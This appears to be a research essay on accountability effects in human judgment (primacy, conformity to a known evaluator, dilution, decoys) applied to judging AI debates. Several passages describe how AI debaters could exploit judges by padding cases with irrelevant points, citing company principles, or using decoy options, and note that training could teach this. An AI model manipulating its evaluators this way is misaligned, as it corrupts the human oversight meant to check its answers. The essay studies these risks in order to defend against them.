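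Questions of strategy are often no easier to check. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, set out the usual objections to scoring intelligence analysts on accuracy. One is that nobody can check a forecast of a policy's effects if the government adopts a different policy, as with the flood wall and the houses. Another is that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts and so look wrong afterwards. The argument over whether the Y2K computer bug was ever a serious threat is an example.

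For such questions, judges can be accountable only for how they reach their verdicts. Tetlock and Mellers describe how this kind of accountability can become a ritual for deflecting criticism, and how analysts can spend their effort convincing superiors that they are rigorous instead of studying the problem. The tournament's raters could learn whether the explanations that convinced them had led them to the right answer, but someone reviewing a judge's reasons for a verdict on immigration can't, and might reward whoever writes the best essay.

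Judging debates with known answers might make judges more disciplined on debates without them. A judge could decide a mixture of both, and be held accountable for her accuracy where the answer is known and for her reasoning where it isn't. In the tournament, individual forecasters held accountable for both accuracy and reasoning were about as accurate as those held accountable only for accuracy, and their explanations persuaded readers almost as often as those of forecasters held accountable only for reasoning. But this would help with value questions only if good habits carry over from one kind of question to the other, which the tournament could not test.

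### The Chichester study and other contrary evidence

Smith tried to reproduce the benefit with 100 club players of ultimate frisbee. They watched the clips from his other studies, in one order or the other, and rated the player once at the end. Smith asked half of them to imagine they were selectors for a club and to write a short paragraph supporting their ratings, which he said he would pass on to the players in the film as feedback. Primacy appeared on all three ratings (general ability, disc control and speed of thought) and was about as strong in this group as in the other.

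Accountability may have appeared to fail here only because the experiment didn't create any. The accountable players reported no more effort or motivation than the others, with a difference of 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Nobody's average was below 5.33, so both groups already believed they were trying fairly hard. Smith points out that his participants knew they would never have to defend their opinions to anyone. Their audience was also odd by Lerner and Tetlock's standards, because the people in the film would read the feedback and would presumably have liked high marks.

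The sample was also small, with 25 people for each combination of order and instruction if the 100 were spread evenly. Showing that accountability removes primacy requires comparing the size of the order effect in two groups, which takes about four times as many people as finding an order effect of that size in one group. The order effect on general ability was about two thirds of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the complete disappearance of such an effect more than half the time.

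Smith also divided his players by how much effort they said they had made, and found primacy in both halves. This is a problem for the idea that accountability works by making people try harder, as is his earlier finding that only players motivated to think showed primacy. But other researchers' results fit the idea. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) found stronger primacy in people who were less willing to think because of mental fatigue. Tetlock and Mellers cite Kruglanski and Freund's work on freezing as evidence that accountable people take evidence against their hypothesis more seriously.

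Petty and Jarvis (1996) noticed that the studies in which thoughtful people show primacy tend to present two clear sides of an issue, such as a prosecution and a defence. They suggested that a thoughtful person who hears a strong case for one side may form a firm opinion straight away and then use her effort to defend it against the other side. Smith similarly suggests that his players worked harder to justify their early view. If this is right, telling a debate judge to expect questions could strengthen primacy in some cases. Tetlock's criminal case is evidence against this, since it also had two clear sides and accountability removed the primacy. But his participants knew they would have to face someone whose views they could not guess, and Smith's players and the people in the studies of motivation mostly did not. Wanting to think hard may not be enough to make people look for objections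 to their own view.

The evidence in favour also comes from small experiments. Tetlock and Boettger's 1989 study had 160 students in 16 conditions, ten in each. Comparing two groups of ten reliably detects only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large for psychology. Studies this size can easily find primacy in one group and miss it in another by chance, and journals at the time rarely published studies that found no effect. Nobody seems to have repeated the criminal-case experiment with several hundred people. Sluga notes a failed attempt to replicate a related finding, that having to justify an earlier decision makes people more committed to a failing course of action.

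The systematic review by Aleksovska (2019) covers 266 experiments on accountability from 211 studies up to 2016, but few concern the order of evidence. Most are about topics such as bargaining, hiring, auditing and shopping. Laboratory results also don't always carry over to professionals. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated copy meeting with real staff from advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, at the expense of the most accurate information.

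The case for an early announcement therefore rests on one clear experiment on primacy, two on recency in auditing, and a personality task that showed the same timing pattern but did not vary order. These results agree with each other and fit a plausible mechanism, which gives them some weight, but they are decades old, and the only well-powered study, the forecasting tournament, did not test order. A laboratory can test whether the announcement helps its own debate judges by giving them the same debates in both orders, warning half of them beforehand, and checking whether the warned judges' verdicts flip less often.

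## Judges who know the views of the person they answer to

Telling judges early that they must justify their verdicts should help less if they can tell which verdict their questioner wants. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this with political opinions, which are closer than Tetlock's criminal case to the value questions a debate judge might face. They predicted three ways of coping with accountability:

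- People who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet taken a position, save effort by adopting the audience's view. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic.
- People who don't know have nothing to copy, so they turn to preemptive self-criticism.
- People who have already taken a position resort to defensive bolstering, because they don't want to seem to lack the courage of their convictions. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers put the most extra money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

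### The experiment on four policies

The 325 students in the 1989 experiment gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, University of California tuition fees, capital punishment and a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons. The researchers promised one group anonymity. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this partner, while others learned that the partner's views were consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

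Everyone wrote down their thoughts about each policy and rated it on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). Half of them wrote first, and the other half rated first, so that they had committed themselves to a position before they put their thoughts on paper. Unlike in the criminal case, all the accountable students knew about the conversation before doing either task. The researchers told them that the partner would see their ratings but that their written thoughts would stay confidential.

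Two coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on the same 1 to 7 scale as in the personality task, and nobody scored 7. A student who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed scored 1. A student torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3.

In the table, a higher attitude score is more liberal, and 4 is the middle of the scale.

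| Expected audience | Attitude, wrote first | Attitude, rated first | Complexity, wrote first | Complexity, rated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among the students who wrote first, those expecting a liberal partner were 0.69 points more liberal than the anonymous group, and those expecting a conservative partner were 0.43 points less liberal. The shift to the right may have been smaller because most of the students were liberal, and the researchers suspect that the mood on campus made them reluctant to move right.

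Students who wrote first for a partner with unknown views gave about the same ratings as the anonymous group but had more complex thoughts. The researchers had worried that these students might move to the middle of the scale to avoid sharp disagreement, but there was little sign of this. The gain in complexity was modest, and even this group averaged 2.05, well below the score of 3 given for seeing two sides of a question without connecting them.

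Accountability had the opposite effect on students who rated first. Their thoughts were less complex than those of the anonymous group, whatever the partner's views, although the difference was only marginal for a conservative partner. Rating first did not simplify the thoughts of students who expected no conversation, so commitment caused bolstering only when students also expected to explain themselves. Since the written thoughts were confidential, the students were probably rehearsing for the conversation.

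The researchers also tested whether personality predicted how people would cope, and mostly found that it didn't. For instance, socially anxious students were no more likely than others to shift towards their audience's views. A laboratory therefore probably can't find independent judges by screening applicants with a personality questionnaire.

### Why thinking first led to more agreement

Only the students who wrote first shifted towards their partner's view, which the researchers did not expect. Students who rated straight away hardly moved, yet if people simply copy their audience's view to save effort, they should do it whether or not they have had time to think. The students who rated straight away didn't need time to work out what their partner would want to hear, because the researchers had told them the partner's position on all four issues.

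The rival explanation is perspective-taking, in which a student who expects to meet a conservative tries to imagine how a conservative thinks about the death penalty, writes down some of those thoughts, and then finds them convincing when she rates the policy. The thoughts that students listed confidentially fit this account. Students who wrote their thoughts first and expected a liberal partner listed more liberal thoughts than the anonymous group (2.00 against 1.75 per issue) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78). Those expecting a conservative showed the opposite pattern. Adjusting for the number of thoughts on each side reduced the shift in ratings but did not eliminate it.

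The adjustment can't prove that the thoughts caused the shift, since someone who had already decided to agree would also list agreeable thoughts. But deciding to agree beforehand wouldn't explain why the students who rated first did not shift.

Perspective-taking partly helped students who expected to face a conservative, since their thoughts were as mixed as those of students who didn't know their partner's views. But the students took only the perspective they expected to meet. Those expecting a liberal and those expecting a conservative ended up 1.12 points apart on the same four issues, though they had the same information about the policies. A debate judge's verdict can therefore depend on who will read it, just as it can depend on order and wording.

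Having the judge write out her reasoning before she votes seems a good rule only if she can't tell what her evaluator thinks. In this experiment, writing first led to the most complex thinking when the audience's views were unknown, but to conformity when they were known. Voting first prevented the conformity, but accountability then led people to bolster the position they had already taken.

All this rests on about 40 students in each condition, at one university in the 1980s. Tetlock had already found in a 1983 study that people who knew their audience's politics shifted their views towards it without thinking in a more complex way, while people who didn't know thought in a more complex way without shifting. At least one study raises doubts about Tetlock's conclusions on these shifts. In *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, undergraduates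 expected to justify performance ratings to one of their actual professors. The doubts came from a control group designed to check for shifts, and the raters seemed mainly worried about giving somebody a bad rating.

### Whether the shift lasts

In a 1973 study by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, people who expected to discuss an issue with an opponent moderated their opinions in advance, then moved back when the experimenters cancelled the discussion. In a 1976 follow-up, people moderated their opinions when the issue mattered little to them but became more extreme when it affected them personally. Most hired judges have little personal stake in the debates they read, so they seem more likely to moderate their opinions.

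Tetlock told Beck that some people shift toward their audience's views deliberately and others without noticing. When the shift is temporary, he calls it "elastic-band", because people return to their original views once the audience is gone. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) suggests that people may moderate their views to look open-minded. It also suggests that people who expect a very persuasive message may agree with it before they hear it, because that hurts their self-esteem less than being won over later. Warning judges that the AI debaters are extremely persuasive might therefore be a mistake.

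The 1989 experiment had no stage in which the conversation was cancelled and the students were asked again, so it doesn't show whether their answers would have shifted back. This doesn't immediately matter for training an AI system, because the laboratory records the verdict while the judge still expects to answer for it. It would matter if the laboratory later asked the judge again anonymously. That would recover her real opinion if the shift was only tactical, but if imagining the evaluator's point of view had changed her mind, her anonymous answer would be shifted too.

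### Auditors and their managers

Auditors, who check companies' accounts, are closer to professionals judging evidence for a boss than students talking politics with a stranger are. A manager reviews a junior auditor's work, and after some months together she usually knows what he likes. She also has a reason to care, because reviewers in Tan and Shankar (2010) gave better performance ratings to subordinates whose work agreed with the reviewer's own opinion.

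Duh, Lin and Liao (2016), in *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance*, gave 78 auditors a case in which the money owed to a company by its customers had changed sharply. The auditors rated from 1 to 10 how well the company's explanation accounted for the change, and listed the evidence they had considered. Some had a manager who distrusted such explanations, some had one who trusted them, and some knew nothing about the manager's attitude. Half expected to meet the manager face to face and half expected a review by e-mail. These are the results for the face-to-face reviews, with the average pieces of evidence each auditor listed:

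| Manager's attitude | Rating of the explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 5.85 | 0.85 | 2.46 |
| Unknown | 5.83 | 1.25 | 1.92 |
| Trusting | 6.92 | 2.85 | 0.08 |

The two groups' ratings differed by about one point, but the evidence they listed differed much more. The 13 auditors with a sceptical manager listed 32 pieces of evidence against the explanation in total, and the 13 with a trusting manager listed one.

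The two groups of auditors seem to have put in similar effort but picked different facts. They listed almost the same amount of evidence in total, 38 pieces for the trusting manager and 43 for the sceptical one, even though the trusting manager also cared about finishing on time and expected auditors to justify extra hours.

The e-mail review narrowed the gap in evidence but not the gap in ratings, which was still 0.92 points. Auditors who expected an e-mail felt less accountable and listed less evidence of every kind. Making the evaluator more distant may therefore make judges' written reasons look more balanced while their verdicts still favor the evaluator's view.

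Shifts also seem to depend on how much room the task leaves for interpretation. Duh, Chang and Chen (2007), in *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments*, compared a loosely structured task, explaining a jump in a client's profit margin, with a more rule-bound one, checking whether purchase orders matched invoices. Auditors rated the client's explanation from 0 to 100, learned what their manager was like, and rated it again. In the loose task, ratings rose by 7.5 points under a trusting manager and fell by 8.5 under a sceptical one. In the rule-bound task, they fell by 7 to 9 points whatever the manager was like.

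That result is weaker than it looks, because the auditors with a trusting manager happened to start at 62.5 and those with a sceptical manager at 73.1. Low ratings tend to rise the second time and high ones tend to fall, so some of the change may have nothing to do with the manager. The final ratings, 70.0 and 64.6, differed significantly only after adjusting for the starting ratings, and with just 12 and 13 auditors in the two groups this is suggestive at best. It does make sense that a clear rule leaves less room to justify the answer the boss prefers. If so, conformity should be worst on questions of value and strategy, where a debate judge has no rule to apply.

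Other studies of auditors mostly point the same way. Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996) found that auditors chose a clean opinion on a company facing a lawsuit when they answered to the client and knew it wanted one, and a qualified opinion when they answered to a partner known to prefer that. *Conscious and Subconscious Influences of a Superior's Known Preferences on the Judgments* reports that 125 senior auditors, from large and small firms, leaned towards their superior's known preference. Peecher (1996) found an effect only when the client had a reputation for integrity, possibly because trusting a dishonest client's explanation is hard to defend, whatever the manager would like.

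The point at which auditors learn their reviewer's preference may also matter. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, points out that firms now review work in progress, so subordinates learn their supervisor's view earlier. He gave auditors a case about whether a company could stay in business. According to Duh, Lin and Liao's summary, the auditors distorted the evidence towards the reviewer's known preference before they decided. Carlson and Russo found the same distortion in jurors, who favoured their own tentative verdict rather than someone else's preference.

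### How a debate judge can guess the wanted verdict

None of these experiments involved judges of AI debates, so what follows is an inference from students and auditors. A laboratory would rarely tell its judges which side should win, but they could often work it out:

- Pay or scores may depend on agreement with an evaluator. On a two-sided question, a judge who learns whether she agreed also learns exactly what the evaluator thinks.
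- Practice debates may come with model verdicts. On a reading comprehension question these teach accuracy, but on immigration policy they teach the opinions of whoever wrote them.
- Reviewers may ask for an explanation only when they disagree with a verdict. After a few such requests, judges know which verdicts go unquestioned.
- Instructions may hint at an answer. A judge who has to check "whether each side took the risks seriously" may conclude that the evaluator wants the cautious option.
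- A debater may supply the answer itself, by claiming that its position matches the company's published principles.
- Judges may see who gets rehired, or compare notes with each other.

Paying for agreement is the most worrying of these, because it can make a bad judge look good. Suppose an evaluator prefers the more cautious policy in 80 of 100 debates. A judge who reads every debate carefully and sometimes disagrees with the evaluator might match him on 70. If she notices the pattern and votes for the cautious policy every time, she matches him on 80 without reading anything. Like a judge who always votes for the status quo, she would also pass every test of order effects. The laboratory would see more agreement and no order effect, and might conclude that its training had worked.

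Rewarding a judge for agreeing with an answer key rewards accuracy. The scheme becomes a problem when a laboratory uses it for questions without a key and rewards agreement with a person's opinion instead.

### What hiding the evaluator's view achieves

In the 1989 experiment, hiding the audience's views prevented the shift and made the students who wrote first think in more complex ways. To get the same benefit, a laboratory would have to keep its opinions to itself, stop paying for agreement on value questions, and choose at random which verdicts to review. It would also have to stop giving feedback on value questions, because the only feedback available there is somebody's opinion.

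Judges who aren't told the views of the person they answer to may still guess them. In the face-to-face reviews, the auditors who knew nothing about their manager rated the explanation almost exactly as those with a sceptical manager did. Turner (2001) also found that auditors with an unknown reviewer generally behaved as if he were sceptical. This guess is fairly harmless for auditors, because scepticism is part of their job. Judges hired by an AI company might guess instead that it wants the answer that sounds safest. If most of them make the same guess, the error won't cancel out over many debates.

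Hiding the evaluator's view also does nothing about the judge's own opinions. The students who wrote first for an unknown partner gave more thought to the opposing view, but they were still on the liberal side of the scale, at 4.68, close to the anonymous group's 4.80.

Accountability also doesn't help a judge who has already committed to a position. Students who gave their ratings before listing their thoughts, for a partner whose views they didn't know, had less complex thoughts than the anonymous group. Asking a debate judge for her opinion after every turn might create the same problem if she expects to defend those opinions later.

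In a 1985 essay, Tetlock suggested studying "multiple advocacy", a scheme by the political scientist Alexander George in which people from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases before its leader. George thought it crucial that the advocates not know what the leader thinks. In an AI debate, this would mean hiding the evaluator's opinion from the debaters as well as the judge, since debaters who knew the opinion could build their cases around it. The opinion may also need to be hidden when the judge is a language model, because such models can side with an opinion stated in their instructions.

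A laboratory could also let judges know the reviewers' views, but tell each judge only that she will answer to one of two reviewers who disagree. She could not please both by agreeing, so she would have to prepare for objections from either side. The 1989 experiment had no such condition, but a replication could easily add one.

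## Accountability and the weight given to irrelevant information

Accountability can strengthen the dilution effect, which is the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the conclusion that people draw from relevant information. If a laboratory tells its judges early that they must justify their verdicts, and keeps its own opinions hidden, the judges will probably take more of what they read into account, including irrelevant information.

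A judge gives a claim even odds, a probability of 0.50. She then learns a fact that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying even odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. An irrelevant fact is equally likely either way, so its ratio is 1 and it should not change her estimate, however many such facts she hears. But if she averages the probabilities that each fact would give on its own, one irrelevant fact, which would give 0.50, lowers her estimate to (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65. Four irrelevant facts lower it to (0.80 + 4 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.56.

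Averaging is only one explanation. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, who demonstrated the effect in 1981 with predictions of students' grades, thought that people judge by resemblance. Someone who studies three hours a week resembles most people's idea of a student with poor grades. If he also plays tennis and keeps house plants, he resembles that idea less, because it doesn't include house plants. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that extra details can also strengthen a prediction or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical they are. Resemblance explains that more easily than averaging does.

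### Robert's grades and David's risk

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to judge two people. The students predicted the grade point average of a student called Robert, and rated on an 11-point scale how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser.

Some students got only relevant facts. They learned that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and that David either had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem or volunteered at a school and hoped to adopt a second child. Others also got irrelevant details, such as that Robert was cheerful and had never dated anyone for more than two months, or that David had hurt his back skiing. A third group got further evidence pointing the same way as the relevant facts, and a fourth got evidence pointing the other way.

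The researchers counted a detail as irrelevant only if at least 80 per cent of a separate group of students rated it as having no value for the prediction. Further groups checked that the details were still uninformative when combined, and that people did not take them as signs of an average person. The instructions said that the information might not be useful, and that anyone who found it useless should answer with the average, which was 3.0 for Robert and 6 for David.

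Before reading anything, half the students learned that they would have a taped interview about how people form impressions. The researchers promised the others that not even the experimenter would know their answers. All the students then wrote down their thoughts for five minutes before making the prediction. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0 or 6, so a higher number means a more extreme prediction.

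| Information | Robert, not accountable | Robert, accountable | David, not accountable | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With opposing evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant details made the unaccountable students' predictions about 45 per cent less extreme for Robert and 38 per cent less extreme for David. They made the accountable students' predictions 82 per cent less extreme in both cases. The accountable students' predictions were then nearly as close to the average as those of students who had read real evidence for the opposite conclusion.

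Accountable students moved towards the average only when something in the description seemed to justify it. They were no more cautious than unaccountable students when they had only relevant facts. When further evidence supported an extreme prediction, they made more extreme predictions than unaccountable students, and the difference was significant for David. These results count against the explanation that accountable people simply avoid extreme answers because they are harder to defend.

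The students' written thoughts show how the irrelevant details changed their predictions. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third thought that someone who played tennis must have a lot of energy and would do well. The same preemptive self-criticism removed the order effect in Tetlock's murder case, but here the extra material contained nothing useful for predicting grades.

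Among students who got irrelevant details, accountability also raised the integrative complexity of these thoughts, from 1.50 to 2.10 for Robert and from 1.60 to 2.10 for David. It made no difference among students who got only relevant facts. Complexity explains only part of the extra dilution. Among students who got irrelevant details, adjusting for complexity weakened the correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction from −0.36 to −0.21 for Robert and from −0.35 to −0.23 for David. Either something else about being accountable also mattered, or the complexity scores measured the relevant kind of thinking poorly.

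The evidence for this result is limited. Each figure in the table is an average over about 20 students, and the difference in dilution between accountable and unaccountable students was only modestly statistically significant in both tasks. The same 160 students did both tasks, so David's case is not an independent replication of Robert's.

### Whether the students made a mistake

People normally assume that what they are told in a conversation matters, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as one of the rules that make conversation possible. If a researcher mentions Robert's tennis, a sensible listener might conclude that tennis has something to do with grades. Tetlock and Boettger raise this objection to their own interpretation, conceding that dilution, and its growth under accountability, may partly reflect students using all the evidence because they thought the interviewer expected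 it. Telling the students that some of the information might not be useful weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

If the conversational explanation is right, dilution might be weak in debate, because a judge who knows that both speakers are trying to win has less reason to assume that everything they mention is relevant.

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested the conversational explanation by giving people reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied. For example, before describing a sales situation, they told half the participants that some of the information might be irrelevant. They report that dilution then did not appear. But Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support for this at best. He argues instead for a motivational explanation,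 and points out that dilution occurs in audits, where the auditor may have to assume that the client is being deceptive. Igou defended the original conclusion, and Kemmelmeier replied that Igou's objections had no merit.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, used a setting closer to a debate. They gave 185 people a shortened version of a real Paris court case in which a man called Siem was accused of a fatal assault. Everyone estimated the chance that he had done it, read more evidence, and estimated it again. The relevant evidence was that Siem had threatened the victim several times, and the irrelevant evidence was that he walked with long strides and wore bright clothes. In one version the evidence came from witnesses rather than straight from the experimenter.

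People who read only about the threats became more confident of his guilt, by 7 points out of 100 with witnesses and 9 without. Among those who also read about his walk and clothes, confidence fell by 1 point with witnesses and rose by 5 without. The irrelevant evidence made a significant difference overall, which counts against a purely conversational explanation. It doesn't rule one out, because readers of a summary can still suppose that whoever shortened it kept the detail about his clothes for a reason. The two groups without witnesses also finished at almost the same estimate, about 70, and differed mainly in where they started.

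In a second study, 100 people estimated how convinced a jury would be. Adding an irrelevant statement from an unreliable witness lowered the estimate from 72 to 64, but an irrelevant statement from a reliable witness did not lower it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that unreliable sources cause more dilution. But in the version with the reliable irrelevant witness, the unreliable witness had given the evidence about the threats, and hardly anyone believed her, so there was little confidence for the irrelevant statement to reduce.

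The conversational explanation therefore probably accounts for some of the dilution, but not all of it. None of these three experiments varied accountability, so they don't show whether accountable people dilute more because they think harder or because they feel more obliged to use the information they were given.

### Accountable auditors

Auditors have a professional reason to ignore irrelevant facts, but they still show dilution. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) summarises earlier studies. Hackenbrack (1992) found that auditors made less extreme judgments of fraud risk when the file also contained irrelevant evidence. Hoffman and Patton (1997) found dilution whether or not auditors were accountable, and Glover (1997) found that accountability did not affect it. Time pressure reduced dilution,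 and managers and partners were less susceptible to it than senior auditors, who rank below them.

Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, disagree with the two 1997 studies. They found that accountability affected how often dilution occurred among internal auditors and how large it was, but the level of the organisation the auditors reported to made no significant difference.

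The claim that accountability magnifies dilution therefore rests mostly on Tetlock and Boettger's experiments with students. Perhaps auditors are so used to having nearly everything they write reviewed that the "unaccountable" auditors in an experiment still think like accountable ones. If so, the extra dilution would appear in experiments with newly hired debate judges but not with people who have worked under review for years. But this is a guess, and the original finding may also have been partly due to chance.

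### Padding as a debating tactic

Suppose Alice defends a true answer with one strong fact that should lead the judge to give it a probability of 0.80, and Bob has no good reply. If Bob adds four irrelevant points and the judge averages them in at 0.50 each, her probability falls to 0.56. Averaging with 0.50 can't take it below 0.50, so dilution alone won't make Alice lose if the judge always votes for the answer she thinks more likely to be right.

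Real verdicts are noisier than that. If a judge who gives Alice a probability of 0.80 votes for her about 80 per cent of the time, and one who gives her 0.56 does so about 56 per cent of the time, the padding raises Bob's chance of winning from 20 to 44 per cent. It also makes any other bias more dangerous. At 0.80, Bob needs an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 to bring the judge to even odds. At 0.56 he needs a ratio of only about 1.3, and a little extra weight on the last speech might be enough. A system trained on these verdicts could learn to pad its arguments without anyone intending it.

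Padding may work even better on judges who must write a justification for somebody to read. If judges lost confidence at the same rate as the students who judged Robert, an unaccountable judge's confidence would fall from 0.80 to about 0.66 and an accountable judge's to about 0.55. This calculation is crude, since a grade prediction is not a probability, and the 1997 studies found no such gap among auditors. Both groups of students wrote down their thoughts, so the difference between them came from expecting the interview, not from writing.

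Accountability also has an advantage for honest debaters, because accountable students responded more strongly to additional relevant evidence. Accountability should therefore help a debater who has three good reasons and hurt a debater who has a single decisive one. However, the debates that Irving and colleagues describe are supposed to narrow to a single point.

Padding can also affect judgments about questions of value. *The Moral Dilution Effect*, a set of four studies with 2,535 participants, found that irrelevant details made people's moral judgments of both good and bad characters less extreme. In a debate, Bob can also explain why an irrelevant detail supposedly matters, whereas the students had to work out for themselves why Robert's cheerfulness might be bad for his grades.

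Padding is a bad tactic for whoever is ahead, because it dilutes her own case. Epstein (2024), in *The "Dilution" Effect and Sharper Advocacy*, likewise advises trial lawyers to argue fewer points. Alice should therefore keep to her strong fact. If she rebuts all four of Bob's points, she uses her limited words on them and may make those points seem important.

### Striking out irrelevant points and other remedies

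Someone other than the judge may have to remove irrelevant points before she reads the transcript. Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant product information weakened people's belief in a product's main benefit even after they had acknowledged that it was irrelevant. Telling a judge to disregard Bob's third point, or having her cross it out herself, may therefore not stop it from affecting her judgment.

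An editor who removes irrelevant points has to know which ones are irrelevant, and this can be hard. When Eilifsen and colleagues asked seven experienced audit managers to sort 41 pieces of evidence by their bearing on fraud, the managers did not always agree. In a debate about value, the two sides often disagree about what is relevant. In the argument over the flood wall, one side may think that the neighbourhood's history has no bearing on the decision, and the other may think it decides the matter, so an editor who deletes the history has taken a side. A safer rule would be to strike out a point only if the debater who made it cannot say in one sentence why it favours their answer. Some padding would survive this rule, since a capable AI system can nearly always think of such a sentence.

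Limiting the number of points each side may make discourages padding without anyone having to decide which points are relevant, but a debater with nothing better to say loses little by padding anyway. Time pressure reduced dilution in auditors, but Kruglanski and Freund found that it strengthens primacy, so hurrying the judge is a poor idea. Telling her beforehand that some points may be irrelevant takes almost no effort, and it worked in Igou and Bless's experiment, if their reading of the data is right.

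Eilifsen and colleagues found that auditors who received the case information and gave their answers as frequencies, such as the number of companies out of 1,000, showed less dilution than those who used probabilities. The improvement came mostly when the irrelevant evidence was favorable to the client, which is the kind a fraudster would offer, and some dilution remained. The method would be hard to use on a question such as immigration policy, which has no population of similar cases to count.

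For factual questions, the judge could instead give each argument a likelihood ratio and let a computer multiply them. Arguments she rates as 1 then have no effect on the result, however many the debater adds. She no longer averages the arguments herself, but if she persuades herself that cheerful people are superficial, she will rate an irrelevant argument about cheerfulness as something other than 1. A laboratory can check how often that happens by inserting irrelevant paragraphs into some debates and comparing the verdicts with those on the originals. It can do this for judges who must justify themselves and for judges who need not. The laboratory doesn't need to know the correct verdicts, as long as people agree that the inserted paragraphs are irrelevant.

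## Accountability and the pull of compromise and dominating options

A debater can add irrelevant options to a question as well as irrelevant facts. For example, when a city is choosing between a low flood wall and a high one, someone might bring up two other walls.

| Plan | Homes protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 600 | $30 million |
| High wall | 900 | $60 million |
| Giant wall | 1,000 | $90 million |
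| Badly sited wall | 850 | $65 million |

Choosing between the low and high walls means deciding whether protecting 300 more homes is worth another $30 million. Mentioning the giant wall doesn't help with that decision, but it makes the high wall the middle option. The high wall then tends to gain support relative to the low one, which is called the compromise effect.

Mentioning the badly sited wall instead produces the attraction effect. That wall costs more than the high wall and protects fewer homes, so researchers say that the high wall dominates it and call it a decoy. Nobody should pick the decoy, but mentioning it leads more people to pick the high wall. It does not do the same for the low wall, which protects fewer homes than the decoy and so does not dominate it.

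Under most theories of choice, adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose one that was already there. The attraction effect breaks this rule. The compromise effect sometimes does too, but the middle option may gain only relative to the other original option, because some people who would have chosen the middle option choose the new one instead.

### The search for a defensible reason

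*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) explains both effects by supposing that people who can't work out what they prefer choose the option they can best defend. The high wall is better than the badly sited one, whatever the listener thinks a home is worth. That is a bad reason for preferring the high wall to the low one, but it is hard to dispute. The middle option is easy to defend because it can't be very far from what any listener wants.

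Simonson therefore expected both effects to grow when people must justify their choices to an audience whose tastes they don't know. In the same situation, Tetlock's accountable readers thought more carefully and stopped showing primacy.

In a pilot study with 147 marketing students, both effects were stronger among those who expected the class to evaluate their choices. In the main experiment, 372 students at three universities chose among beers, cars, calculators and other products, each described by two numbers. Some were promised confidentiality, while the others had to put their names on their answers and learned that the class would evaluate everyone's choices and might ask them to justify their own.

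One student might choose between a $1.90 beer rated 65 for quality and a $2.80 beer rated 75. Another might also see a decoy, either a $3.10 beer rated 75 or a $2.20 beer rated 65. The original beer with the same rating and a lower price dominates the decoy. The table gives the percentage who chose each brand without a decoy and with a decoy that the brand dominated.

| Brand | Confidential, no decoy | Confidential, decoy | Accountable, no decoy | Accountable, decoy |
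|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer | 36 | 42 | 27 | 44 |
| $2.80 beer | 64 | 67 | 73 | 87 |
| Car with smoother ride | 33 | 59 | 44 | 65 |
| Car with better mileage | 67 | 69 | 56 | 83 |

On average, a decoy raised a brand's share by 9 points among students whose choices were confidential and by 20 points among accountable students. The individual figures are noisy because each comes from only about 60 students, and the car with the smoother ride gained slightly more in the confidential group. Simonson's test pools all the choices and adjusts for how much each student said the attributes mattered. It found that dominating a decoy multiplied the odds of choosing a brand by about 3.2 for confidential choices and 5.0 for accountable ones. The difference was statistically significant but not overwhelming.

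The accountable students also seem to have guessed at their classmates' tastes. They were much more likely than the others to choose the expensive beer when it dominated a decoy (87 against 67 per cent), but hardly more likely to choose the cheap beer when it did (44 against 42 per cent). Simonson suspects they expected the class to think better of someone who bought good beer.

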